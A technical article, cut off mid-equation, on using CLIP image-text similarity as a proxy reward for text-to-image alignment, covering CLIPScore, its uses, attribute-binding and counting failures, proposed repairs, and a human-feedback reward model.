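# Proxy Reward Models for Text-to-Image Alignment and Their Failure Modes

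## How image-text similarity scores work and why they stand in for human judgement

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces an image from a written description called the prompt. Text-to-image alignment is the effort to make the image show what the prompt describes, which requires a way to check whether it does. People judge this well, often at a glance, but developers want to check millions of images, so they use automatic scores in place of human judgement. The first such score to be widely adopted uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021, to measure how similar the image and prompt are.

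An image-text similarity score becomes a proxy reward when someone optimises it in place of the human judgement it predicts, for instance by using it to pick images or by training a generator to raise it. The score never agrees entirely with human judgement, and much of the research in this field studies where the two differ.

Prompt fidelity is the degree to which an image shows what its prompt asks for. It is separate from image quality, meaning realism or attractiveness. Given the prompt "The brown dog chases the black dog around a tree", from *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024), a generator might draw two dogs playing in a yard or make the black dog do the chasing. Either image would fail the prompt but could still be attractive. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, had raters judge fidelity and quality separately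 for Google's generator, Imagen. For quality, raters compared a generated image with a real one and picked the more photorealistic. For fidelity, they saw one image with its caption and answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to whether the caption described it accurately, scored as 100, 50 or 0. Raters picked Imagen's image as more realistic 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. Imagen scored 91.4 on fidelity and the real images scored 91.9, so Imagen's images matched their captions about as well as real ones did, though they looked noticeably less real.

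Prompt alignment and image quality can even conflict. When Saharia and colleagues increased the guidance weight, which makes the generator follow the prompt more closely, the images matched the prompt better but became oversaturated and unnatural.

### CLIP: two encoders and a matching task

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web by searching for text that included one of 500,000 queries, keeping up to 20,000 pairs per query. The text people had already put with their pictures served as supervision, so nobody wrote labels for the purpose.

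CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. In the ViT-B/32 version, the image encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, and each encoder outputs 512 numbers. Each image and each text becomes a single vector, no matter how many objects, colours and relations the text mentions.

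Training teaches the encoders to match images with their own texts. Each step takes a batch of N pairs, encodes everything, scales every vector to length one, and computes the cosine between every image and every text. The cosine of two vectors measures how closely they point the same way: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. This gives N × N cosines, of which N belong to true pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

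$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of all N texts in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for text $i$, out of all N images. The temperature $\tau$, which CLIP learns along with its other parameters, controls how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a text whose cosine is 0.02 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, so small differences between CLIP cosines can matter.

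OpenAI first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but found this too slow. For CLIP, it switched to what the paper calls a potentially easier proxy task, predicting only which text as a whole goes with which image, and trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs.

The loss depends only on the differences between cosines in a batch. Adding 0.1 to every cosine leaves each fraction unchanged, so training does not tie any particular value, such as 0.3, to a grade such as "this image is correct". The wrong texts in a batch also mostly describe quite different images, so recognising the main objects is often enough to find the right text. Lin blames this shortcut for CLIP's weakness at details such as which colour belongs to which object.

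### From cosine to CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a standard metric. For a text vector $c$ and an image vector $v$,

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

Hessel and colleagues put the words "A photo depicts" in front of the text, which slightly improved agreement with people. They never saw a negative cosine and generally saw values from about 0 to 0.4, so they multiplied the cosine by 2.5 only to spread the scores over roughly 0 to 1. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out that the formal maximum is 2.5. A different scaling is common for generated images. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2025) defines the score as $\max(0,\, 100 \cdot \cos)$ and reports averages of around 36 for ordinary generators. The same image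 can therefore have a "CLIPScore" of 0.9 on the first scale and 36 on the second.

In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of many generated images as a good or bad match for its prompt, and took the majority verdict. They printed the CLIP values for a few of these images, and the last two columns below apply the two scalings to those values.

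| Prompt | Human verdict | CLIP cosine | × 2.5 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an apple and a deer | good | 0.379 | 0.948 | 37.9 |
| an apple and a deer | bad | 0.360 | 0.900 | 36.0 |
| a book and a teddy bear | good | 0.324 | 0.810 | 32.4 |
| a book and a teddy bear | bad | 0.352 | 0.880 | 35.2 |

The good image scores higher than the bad one for the apple and the deer, but lower for the book and the teddy bear. Both bad images also outscore the good image of the book and the bear, so no single cut-off could accept both good images and reject both bad ones. This is a problem for a judge, which has to decide whether an image is correct. A picker only needs to rank the candidates for a single prompt in the right order. Kim and colleagues chose these examples to show scorers going wrong, so the examples don't indicate how often this happens.

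The usual measure of how well a scorer orders images is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect scorer gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The table has two good and two bad images, which make four possible pairings, and the good image scores higher in two of them, so the AUROC is 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on order, it needs no cut-off, and multiplying the scores by 2.5 or 100 doesn't change it. Kim and colleagues compute it separately for each prompt, over 50 images, and then average across prompts. This suits a scorer used to pick among images made for the same prompt, but a scorer whose values shift from one prompt to the next could do well on it and still be a poor judge of images from different prompts.

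### Why the score became the default

Older caption metrics compare a machine-written caption with captions that people wrote for the same photograph. A text-to-image prompt, such as "a panda making dough", usually has no reference image, and even if one existed, a good generated image might look nothing like it. CLIPScore can still score the generated image because it needs only that image and the prompt.

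A similarity score also needs no human rater, which saves a lot of time. Kim and colleagues' benchmark has 27,500 images with three human labels each, or 82,500 labels in total. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, scoring the whole benchmark would take about seven minutes.

CLIP accepts any prompt of up to 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a conventional classifier is limited to a fixed list of categories. Every step from pixels to cosine is also differentiable, so a computer can work out how to change each pixel to raise the score. A human rating doesn't provide this information. OpenAI also published the trained networks, so anyone could run them.

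These advantages explain why people used the score first, and perhaps why they kept using it despite early doubts, but none of them concerns accuracy.

### Four uses

The earliest prominent use was ranking candidates. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) presented DALL-E, OpenAI's first well-known generator, in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*. For each caption, they generated 512 images, scored each against the caption with CLIP, and kept the best. This procedure is called best-of-n, where n is the number of images generated per prompt. Raters who compared DALL-E with an earlier generator, DF-GAN, chose DALL-E's image as the better match for the caption 93.3% of the time. That figure reflects both the generator and CLIP's ranking, since raters saw only DALL-E's top-ranked images. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) described Google's Parti in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich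 Text-to-Image Generation*. They generated 16 images per prompt and ranked them with CoCa, a model similar to CLIP that Google had trained on the same data as Parti. Imagen's developers reported results on random samples without ranking, so published results from those years do not all measure the same thing.

A second use is to compare generators by averaging the score over many prompts and preferring the one with the higher average. While developing Imagen, Saharia and colleagues chose between designs by plotting CLIP score, for fidelity to the prompt, against FID, for realism. FID compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. An average can hide differences between kinds of prompt. Hu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open generator, beat a rival on prompts containing the word "car" (36.10 against 35.68) but lost on prompts containing "dog" (36.37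 against 37.24). These gaps of 0.42 and 0.87 points on the 100-point scale, less than 0.01 in cosine similarity, are smaller than the gap of about two or three points between the good and bad images in the table above.

CLIP scores are also used to filter training data, which is less visible and probably more consequential. Text from the web often has little to do with the image beside it. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started from about 50 billion image-text pairs, computed the CLIP cosine similarity of each, and dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed about 90% of the pairs and left just under 6 billion, subsets of which were used to train Stable Diffusion. Such filtering helps, at least for training new CLIP-style models. In *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for dataset design, a model trained on 12.8 billion unfiltered pairs classified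 72.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and one trained on the 30% with the highest CLIP scores reached 76.4%. In a smaller run, keeping the top 10% gave lower accuracy (54.3%) than keeping the top 30% (57.8%), so a stricter filter is not always better.

The filtering also means that the scorer is not independent of the generator. Stable Diffusion was trained on pairs that CLIP had filtered and processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and CLIPScore then uses CLIP to score its images. This may favour such generators in a comparison, though it is hard to say by how much. Switching to another version of CLIP does not necessarily make the score more independent. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, and most open replications are trained on the LAION datasets, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how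 OpenAI's CLIP selects the pairs used to train the next CLIP.

The fourth use makes the score a target for training or generation. An early case is VQGAN-CLIP, an open-source generator that starts from a rough image and changes it step by step to raise its CLIP similarity to the prompt. Wang, Shen and Lim (2023) ran it for up to 300 steps per image in *RePrompt*. This process changes only the image and leaves the networks fixed, while fine-tuning on a reward changes the generator. The generator makes images, the scorer grades them, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring images more likely. Kim and colleagues did this to Stable Diffusion v2.1 with CLIP as the reward. When they trained too long, both prompt fidelity and image quality got worse, a failure known as reward hacking.

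A common safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If $p_0$ is the original generator and $p_\theta$ the one in training, then for a prompt $z$ and images $x$ the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot|z)}\left[r(x, z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot|z)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot|z)\right)$$

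The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty that is zero while the generator behaves as it did at the start, and grows as it begins to produce images that the original would rarely have made. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the generator close to its starting point, where the scorer is more likely to be right, but limits how much the generator can improve. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, listed this penalty among the reasons to expect better results from reinforcement learning than from their own simpler method. Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it can only choose among images that the unchanged generator produces.

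### What the score was validated on

Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to grade machine-written captions for photographs, and they have good evidence that it works for that purpose. On one set of 17,000 expert ratings, its rank correlation with the experts (Kendall's τ, times 100) was 51.2. The best older metric reached 50.1 and the widely used SPICE 44.9, both with the help of four or five human-written captions per photograph. To rule out memorised images, they also tested CLIPScore on 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. It matched the majority's preferred caption in 86% of cases, while people agreed with one another in 93%. In another test, which changed a single noun phrase in a correct caption, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle", the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time.

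It did less well outside plain descriptions of photographs. On clip-art it easily beat chance but did worse than the metrics that use reference captions. On news photographs it agreed with people on 65% of pairs, while METEOR, an old word-matching metric, agreed with them on 93%.

Hardly any of this carries over automatically to generated images. Choosing among a generator's images means ranking different images for the same prompt, and none of these tests does this. The tests with the 250 photographs and the swapped nouns hold the image fixed and vary the caption, while the expert ratings pool image-caption pairs from many photographs. Suppose the cosine were the true match plus an amount that depends only on the image, perhaps larger for pictures with one clear object in the middle. With the image fixed, that amount is the same for every caption, so the score ranks captions perfectly. But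 the amount can differ between images, so with the prompt fixed, the score can rank the wrong picture higher. A test that compares captions for one photograph would never reveal this fault, and a test that pools many photographs would give a lower correlation without showing why.

Generators also make different errors, such as putting three dogs where the prompt asked for two or making the wrong dog brown. A test that swaps one noun for another gives little evidence of whether the score drops when a number or colour is wrong. Hessel and colleagues did not test any collection of images from a text-to-image model, and their conclusion covers only literal image description, with some support for clip-art and for alt-text, the descriptions that people attach to online pictures for readers who cannot see them. Others extended that conclusion to generators. In 2023, Lee and colleagues observed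 that most earlier work had measured fidelity with CLIP or CoCa, and that such scores are not calibrated with human intent.

When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, they listed counting the objects in an image among the tasks it did poorly, partly on the evidence of a test with synthetic scenes. Saharia and colleagues cited them the following year in the Imagen paper, writing that "CLIP is ineffective at counting", and gave this as one reason for using human raters. They also had people compare generators on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts they wrote, with separate categories for colours and for numbers of objects. They still used the CLIP score for most of their own design choices.

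## What a single similarity number can lose: theory and tests of CLIP itself

CLIP's trouble with counting is one of several weaknesses that appear even on photographs. Researchers have focused most on attribute binding, the ability to tell which property belongs to which object, such as distinguishing "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere". A common explanation for CLIP's difficulty with this is that it treats a caption as a "bag of words", registering what the caption mentions but not how the parts go together.

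### The bag-of-words account

Suppose the text encoder has a fixed vector for each word and simply adds them up. Write $r$, $b$, $c$ and $s$ for the vectors of "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", and ignore "a" and "and", which occur in both captions. After scaling to length one, "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" get the vectors

$$t_1 = \frac{r + c + b + s}{\|r + c + b + s\|}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{b + c + r + s}{\|b + c + r + s\|}$$

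The order of a sum doesn't matter, so $t_1 = t_2$, and both captions have the same cosine with every possible image.

This affects a model used to pick between images as much as one used to judge them. Let image A show the red cube and blue sphere, and let image B show a blue cube and red sphere. If A outscores B for the first prompt, it outscores B by the same amount for the second, where B is the right choice. The model therefore picks correctly for exactly one of the two prompts, which is no better than choosing at random.

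The account explains any error that depends on arrangement, such as confusing which dog chases which. It doesn't explain counting errors, because "two dogs" and "three dogs" contain different words and so have different sums.

Real text encoders do more than add words, but a sum approximates their output fairly well. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) approximated CLIP's text vectors as sums of "ideal words", one vector for each component of the phrase. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) instead added one vector per object in two-object scenes, such as one for "red cube" and one for "blue sphere". These sums accounted for at least 90% of the variation in CLIP's text vectors, and for 75% to 84% in its image vectors for a set of rendered animals.

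Adding objects is not the same as adding words, and much of the later dispute turns on the difference. Suppose the vector for "red cube" is $r + c + w_{rc}$, where $w_{rc}$ is whatever the pair has beyond its two words. Leaving aside the scaling to length one, swapping the colours now changes the score of image $v$ by

$$v \cdot (w_{rc} + w_{bs} - w_{bc} - w_{rs})$$

CLIP is a bag-of-words model if the $w$ terms are zero. Nonzero $w$ terms encode the binding in the vectors, but the score reflects it only if the image vector has a matching component.

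### Why training seldom corrects the error

If a training batch contains both an image's own caption and the same caption with its colours swapped, a bag-of-words scorer can give the correct one a probability of at most one half. Its loss on that image is then at least $\log 2$ (about 0.69), a substantial penalty. If the batch contains no such caption, ignoring which colour belongs to which object does not raise the loss. Similarly, CLIP learns to count from "three dogs on a beach" only if the batch also contains something like "two dogs on a beach".

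Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, made this precise for a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the wrong caption is a deliberate swap of the right one, and $\pi'$ the chance that a randomly drawn caption happens to mention the same objects and attributes. Take any scorer and replace it with a version that ignores pairings. Lo proved that the loss rises by at most

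$$(\pi + \pi')\log 2$$

plus a term that is tiny when the other captions are easy to reject. If the two chances add up to one in a million, say, learning to bind improves the loss by less than 0.000001. Lo treats both chances as vanishingly small for captions from the web. Even a scorer that got every pairing backwards would pay only $\pi$ times its average margin between right and swapped captions. The best possible scorer under this loss does bind, but training has almost nothing to gain by finding it.

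### Caption-swap tests

The first evidence for the account came from benchmarks. Each example in Thrush and colleagues' Winoground (2022) has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and the scorer has to match each caption to its image. Lo describes strong models as performing near chance on it. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), Paiss and colleagues tested counting with CountBench, a set of images whose captions state how many objects they show, from two to ten. The scorer has to rank the true number above the others. Later work cites the paper as evidence that CLIP cannot count.

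*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the largest of these early tests, ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), which has more than 50,000 cases. Each case has one photograph, its true caption, and one or more corrupted captions. The attribution part swaps two attributes, the relation part alters how two objects relate, and two further parts shuffle the words of captions from the photo collections COCO and Flickr30k. A standard CLIP model picks the true caption 63% of the time on both attribution and relation, where guessing gives 50%. The word-order parts offer five captions per photograph, and the model picks the true one 48% of the time on COCO and 60% on Flickr30k, where guessing gives 20%.

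Lo calls this "near chance" as well. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes such results better, as usually above chance but far from satisfying. Some of the margin above chance may not come from binding. In ordinary photographs one pairing is often more plausible than the other (green grass and a white dog, for example), so a scorer could do fairly well by favouring the likelier caption.

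Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that the training objective was at fault, because a model can do well at retrieval on large datasets without learning how captions are composed. They added captions with swapped words to the training batches and called the resulting model NegCLIP. It scores 71% on attribution, 81% on relation, and 86% and 91% on two word-order tests. The word-order gains are the least convincing, because shuffling produces captions such as "a dirt with a small road on a red moped", which a model can reject without using the image. A later benchmark, SugarCrepe (2023), uses fluent and plausible wrong captions to prevent this.

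### The binding is there, but the comparison loses it

A caption-swap test shows only that the final score doesn't capture the binding. Either encoder might have dropped it, or both might have kept it in forms that don't match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, distinguished these possibilities by testing each encoder alone.

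They used computer-rendered scenes of two coloured objects, so that no pairing was more natural than another. One set, CLEVR, shows cubes, spheres and cylinders, and two others, PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, show animals. CLIP chose the true caption over the swapped one 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, so it was close to guessing when neither caption was more plausible.

Koishigarina and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a vector without changing the encoder. One probe predicted the colour of the cube, another the colour of the sphere, and so on. On two-object combinations not seen in training, the probes predicted the right colour from CLIP's image vectors 96% of the time for CLEVR, where guessing among eight colours would be right about 12% of the time. With text vectors, they were right essentially every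 time. The results for the animals were similar.

The probe needs more than a list of the colours present, because it must also identify which colour goes with the cube. As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to report which colours were present, and probed those. Accuracy fell to 66% on image vectors and 85% on text vectors. The 85% is high for an encoder meant to ignore binding, so the text result is weaker evidence than the image result. In another test, a classifier using CLIP's image vectors detected whether a single red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes, with over 80% accuracy for up to 35 objects. CLIP's own comparison of the same images with captions stayed at chance. The colour probes did become less accurate on image vectors as scenes grew more crowded, dropping from about 90% with two objects to around 60% in the most crowded scenes.

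If both vectors contain the binding, a change of coordinates might align them. Koishigarina and colleagues replaced the usual score $v \cdot t$ with $v \cdot At$ and trained only the matrix $A$, including swapped captions among the wrong answers. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE.

This result rules out the strict bag-of-words account, because no matrix $A$ could separate $At_1$ from $At_2$ if $t_1$ and $t_2$ were identical. The two captions get vectors that differ, but in a direction that hardly affects their cosine similarity with the image.

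The recovery is only partial. On real photographs, the matrix raised ARO attribution accuracy from 63% to 69% and relation accuracy from 63% to 82%, but only when training included swapped captions. Without them, attribution accuracy was only 64%, and word-order accuracy on COCO captions fell from 48% to 32%. On the rendered scenes, the matrix worked nearly as well without deliberate swaps, probably because CLEVR has only 192 two-object combinations, so ordinary batches already contain many near misses. We would expect this from the argument about the loss.

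The matrix also fails on colour-object pairs that were absent from training. In the tests above, the training data for the probes and the matrix included brown cubes, but not beside the particular second object used in the test. On a different dataset, which keeps some colour-object pairs out of training, the matrix scored 1.29% and a fully fine-tuned CLIP 0.25%. With the same scenes reshuffled so that every pair appeared in training, the matrix reached 94.3%. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on COCO, accuracy at naming ImageNet photographs fell from 56% to 46%.

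Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation. CLIP's vector for "red cube" does not follow by any simple rule from its vectors for "red" and "cube", and a small neural network could not learn to predict it. In effect, each encoder has memorised its own $w$ term for each pair, so a map that aligns the familiar pairs is little help in aligning an unfamiliar one. When they trained two-encoder models from scratch on synthetic scenes with enough variety, the models learned a simpler rule, in which colour and shape vectors are multiplied rather than added, and bound new pairs correctly.

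### Is there a proof that it cannot work?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Is CLIP ideal?*, arguing that no placement of image and text vectors on a sphere can represent basic image content and also handle attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. If so, better training could not fix these failures in any score of this kind.

Their argument on binding starts from what an ideal encoder should do with an image of two objects, $x$ and $y$. Its vector should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from those of all others, and the best such point is the sum of the two, scaled to length one. Next, a red car is still mostly a car, so adding the attribute $a$ should shift an object's vector only slightly, towards the text vector for that attribute:

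$$i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\, i(x) + p\, t(a)$$

Here $\delta$ is small, and $p$ is the same for any two objects that are equally associated with the attribute. Adding the vectors for $x$ with attribute $a$ and $y$ with attribute $b$ gives, up to scaling,

$$(1-\delta)\,[\,i(x) + i(y)\,] + p\, t(a) + q\, t(b)$$

where $q$ plays the same role for $b$ as $p$ does for $a$. Swapping the attributes leaves this unchanged, so the two images share one vector and no score can tell them apart.

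The argument depends on the assumption that redness shifts every object in the same direction. This sets the $w$ terms to zero, which already assumes the bag-of-words account. Kang and colleagues checked that random noise in the shift doesn't restore the binding, but a trained encoder could add a non-random component specific to red cars. The first step is also stronger than necessary, because recognising objects requires only that those present score higher than those absent, and many placements satisfy this besides the one that maximises the gap.

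Lo restated the requirements as explicit inequalities and showed that vectors satisfying all of them exist in as few as $2k$ dimensions for scenes of $k$ objects. CLIP has at least 512 dimensions, so proving that two separate encoders compared by cosine similarity cannot bind would require further assumptions. Lo's limits apply to particular encoding schemes. If an encoder builds its vector by adding up $k$ role-tagged parts, the gap between a right and a swapped description shrinks as $2/k$, so the gap for a ten-object prompt is a fifth of the gap for a two-object prompt. If it nests such sums inside one another, the gap shrinks exponentially with depth, and at 512 dimensions it becomes indistinguishable from noise after a few levels.

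The experiments mostly support Lo on this point. Koishigarina and colleagues raised accuracy on colour binding from near chance to about 95% with a single matrix, although Kang and colleagues concluded that re-projecting CLIP's vectors could not help. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy on spatial tests stayed near chance after fine-tuning CLIP or training a small network on its two vectors, including 25% on What'sUp, a four-way test of object positions. Koishigarina and colleagues got 54% on What'sUp with their matrix, but they trained it on half of that benchmark, while Kang and colleagues trained on synthetic scenes. The disagreement is therefore probably about how well the learned correction transfers, which limits the correction but doesn't make it geometrically impossible.

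Lo also measured how far apart 18 existing text encoders place swapped captions. The distances were only 25% to 35% of the maximum possible for captions equally close to a neutral caption that lists the same words without pairing them. The encoders could therefore place swapped captions much further apart, which suggests that the training objective and the form of the learned code keep the captions close together.

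### Repairs

Some repairs keep the single cosine and change the vectors. Others use the smaller-scale vectors from which CLIP builds its two summary vectors, one for each word or part of a word and one for each image patch. The table shows accuracy on ARO attribution, where random guessing scores 50%. The starting scores differ because the repairs use different versions of CLIP.

| Repair | What it changes | Before | After |
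|---|---|---|---|
| NegCLIP | retrains both encoders with swapped captions | 63% | 71% |
| Linear map | multiplies the text vector by a trained matrix | 63% | 69% |
| DCSM | trains a small network on all word-patch cosines | 61.8% | 68.1% |
| ABE-CLIP, on plain CLIP | adjusts word vectors and matches them to patches | 61.9% | 67.1% |
| ABE-CLIP, on FG-CLIP | the same | 64.7% | 84.5% |
| BindCLIP | assigns words to patches under a shared budget | 61.6% | 63.5% |

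Kang and colleagues propose DCSM, which computes the cosine between every word and every patch, then uses a small network to detect patterns in the resulting grid. Its largest gain was in spatial layout, from 30.5% to 63.7% on What'sUp.

*ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. For "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", it pushes the vector for "cube" towards red and away from yellow, compares each word with the five image patches that match it best, and combines the average similarity with the ordinary CLIP score. This helped plain CLIP little, and the smaller of two models stayed at 64.9% on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps. On FG-CLIP, a variant trained to match phrases to image regions, it raised the SugarCrepe score from 71.0% to 82.0%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on patch vectors that plain CLIP does not have. Zhang and colleagues also chose how to weight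 the two scores by searching on the test datasets, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

*BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that frozen CLIP still encodes binding information, and trains about half a million parameters to read it out. The method assigns words to image patches so that the more of a patch is assigned to one word, the less is available to the others. The gains were small. ARO attribution rose by 1.8 points and relation by 3.4. On SugarCrepe's attribute swaps, the gain was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 6.6, so it could be zero. On the strictest form of What'sUp, which requires getting both arrangements in a pair right, the method solved 17 of 410 pairs, compared with 4 for CLIP.

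Song and colleagues also found a reason to distrust overall benchmark scores. A simple baseline that added word-patch similarities to CLIP's score beat BindCLIP on SugarCrepe as a whole. It did so by favouring shorter captions, which helps because many of SugarCrepe's wrong captions have an extra phrase. When the captions were the same length, the baseline's advantage disappeared.

Another drawback of BindCLIP for text-to-image work is that it compares two captions for one image. Someone choosing among generated images has one prompt and many images, so they would first have to write a rival caption. The other repairs in the table give each image its own score, but these experiments did not test them on choosing among generated images.

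### A colour test on generated images

One small test did use generated images. In *Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis with Attention Map Control of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP could measure progress on prompts of the form "a red car and a blue bench". They took 100 images that every respondent in their user study had judged correct, which gave 200 coloured objects. For each object, they used CLIP to score the image against the object's name paired with each of 11 colours, such as "a red car" and "a blue car". CLIP ranked the right colour first for only 43% of the objects.

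Guessing would give 9%, so CLIP clearly detects colour. A scorer that recognised both colours perfectly but could not tell which object had which would get about half right, because it would pick the same colour for both objects. The 43% is thus roughly what the bag-of-words account predicts, although confusion between similar colours could also produce it. Koishigarina and colleagues object to tests of this design. They argue that "yellow cube" may reasonably match a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube better than "yellow sphere" does, because it describes part of each object, and that a fair test should describe the whole scene. The objection has some force when CLIP scores full prompts, but less when it is used to check objects one at a time.

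The test also covers only correct images, so it shows CLIP favouring the wrong colour for good images but not how often it would accept bad ones, which depends on the mistakes generators make. In the same user study, people judged only 30% of Stable Diffusion's images correct for two-colour prompts built from common objects. Wang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure: a colour on the wrong object, one object replacing another, and a missing object. A bag-of-words scorer can detect a missing bench but not two swapped colours, and the study did not count the failures by kind. Many real prompts also describe a single object, so there are no colours to swap. The caption tests establish that the weakness exists, but they contain only cases chosen to expose it, so their error rates don't measure how often it would change the choice between two generated images.

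## The colour, count and background experiment

Researchers need images from a real generator, and people's judgments of them, to measure how often a scorer prefers the wrong image. Lee and colleagues collected both in early 2023, for prompts that specify a colour, number of objects or background. They chose these because generators often get them wrong, and they wanted to fix the generator by training it on human feedback. They used CLIP only as a baseline, so their study is much better evidence about the generator's mistakes than about CLIP's.

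### Prompts and labels

Lee and colleagues built 2,774 prompts from short lists: nine colours, the numbers one to six, eight backgrounds (forest, city, moon, field, sea, table, desert and San Francisco) and 25 objects, such as dogs, donuts and airplanes. Typical prompts are "A green colored dog", "Four dogs" and "A dog on the moon", and some combine the categories, as in "Two blue dogs in the forest". Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated 27,528 images, with either 60 or 6 per prompt depending on the category. Labellers saw three images at a time for the same prompt and marked each one good or bad, or skipped it if they found it hard to judge.

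| Category | Images | Good | Bad | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| Combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |
| All, as reported | 27,528 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 5.0% |

So the generator usually got the colour or background right, but got the number of objects right only about a third of the time. These shares are probably approximate. Weighted by the number of images, the four categories give 42.6% good overall, not 46.5%. Lee and colleagues describe the labels as class-balanced but don't explain how they balanced them, and the balancing may account for the difference.

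Each prompt also names only one kind of object, so the study doesn't test whether colours are matched to the right objects. CLIP has trouble with this kind of attribute binding in prompts such as "a red cube and a blue sphere". The closest possible error here is a colour that appears on the background instead of the object.

### Learning a reward from the labels

The scorer that Lee and colleagues trained on these labels joins the image and prompt vectors from a frozen copy of CLIP end to end and feeds them to a small network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. CLIPScore starts from the same kind of vectors, so anything the learned reward adds must come from using them differently. That seems possible, because Koishigarina and colleagues found that cosine similarity doesn't capture all the information in the vectors.

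Write $r_\phi(x, z)$ for the reward of image $x$ and prompt $z$, and let $y$ be 1 if the labeller marked the image good and 0 if bad. The main part of the training minimises the squared error:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,z,y)}\left[(y - r_\phi(x,z))^2\right]$$

The average squared error is smallest when the reward equals the probability that a labeller would call the image good. An output of 0.7 can therefore be read as an estimated 70% chance that a labeller would call the image good, an interpretation that a cosine similarity of 0.3 lacks. In principle, the reward could be used to judge whether a single image is good as well as to pick the best of several.

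However, the network can reduce this error without looking at the image. It could learn that colour prompts usually succeed and count prompts usually fail, and output about 0.7 for every colour prompt and 0.35 for every count prompt. Every image for a prompt would then get the same score, so the network couldn't choose among them.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a second task. For each image labelled good, they wrote altered versions of its prompt, such as "blue dog" and "green dog" for a picture of a red dog. The network then has to pick the true prompt out of all $N$ candidates $z_1, \dots, z_N$. Its rewards give candidate $i$ the probability

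$$P_\phi(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,z_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_\phi(x,z_j)/\tau}}$$

and if $i'$ is the true prompt, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\phi(i' \mid x)\right]$$

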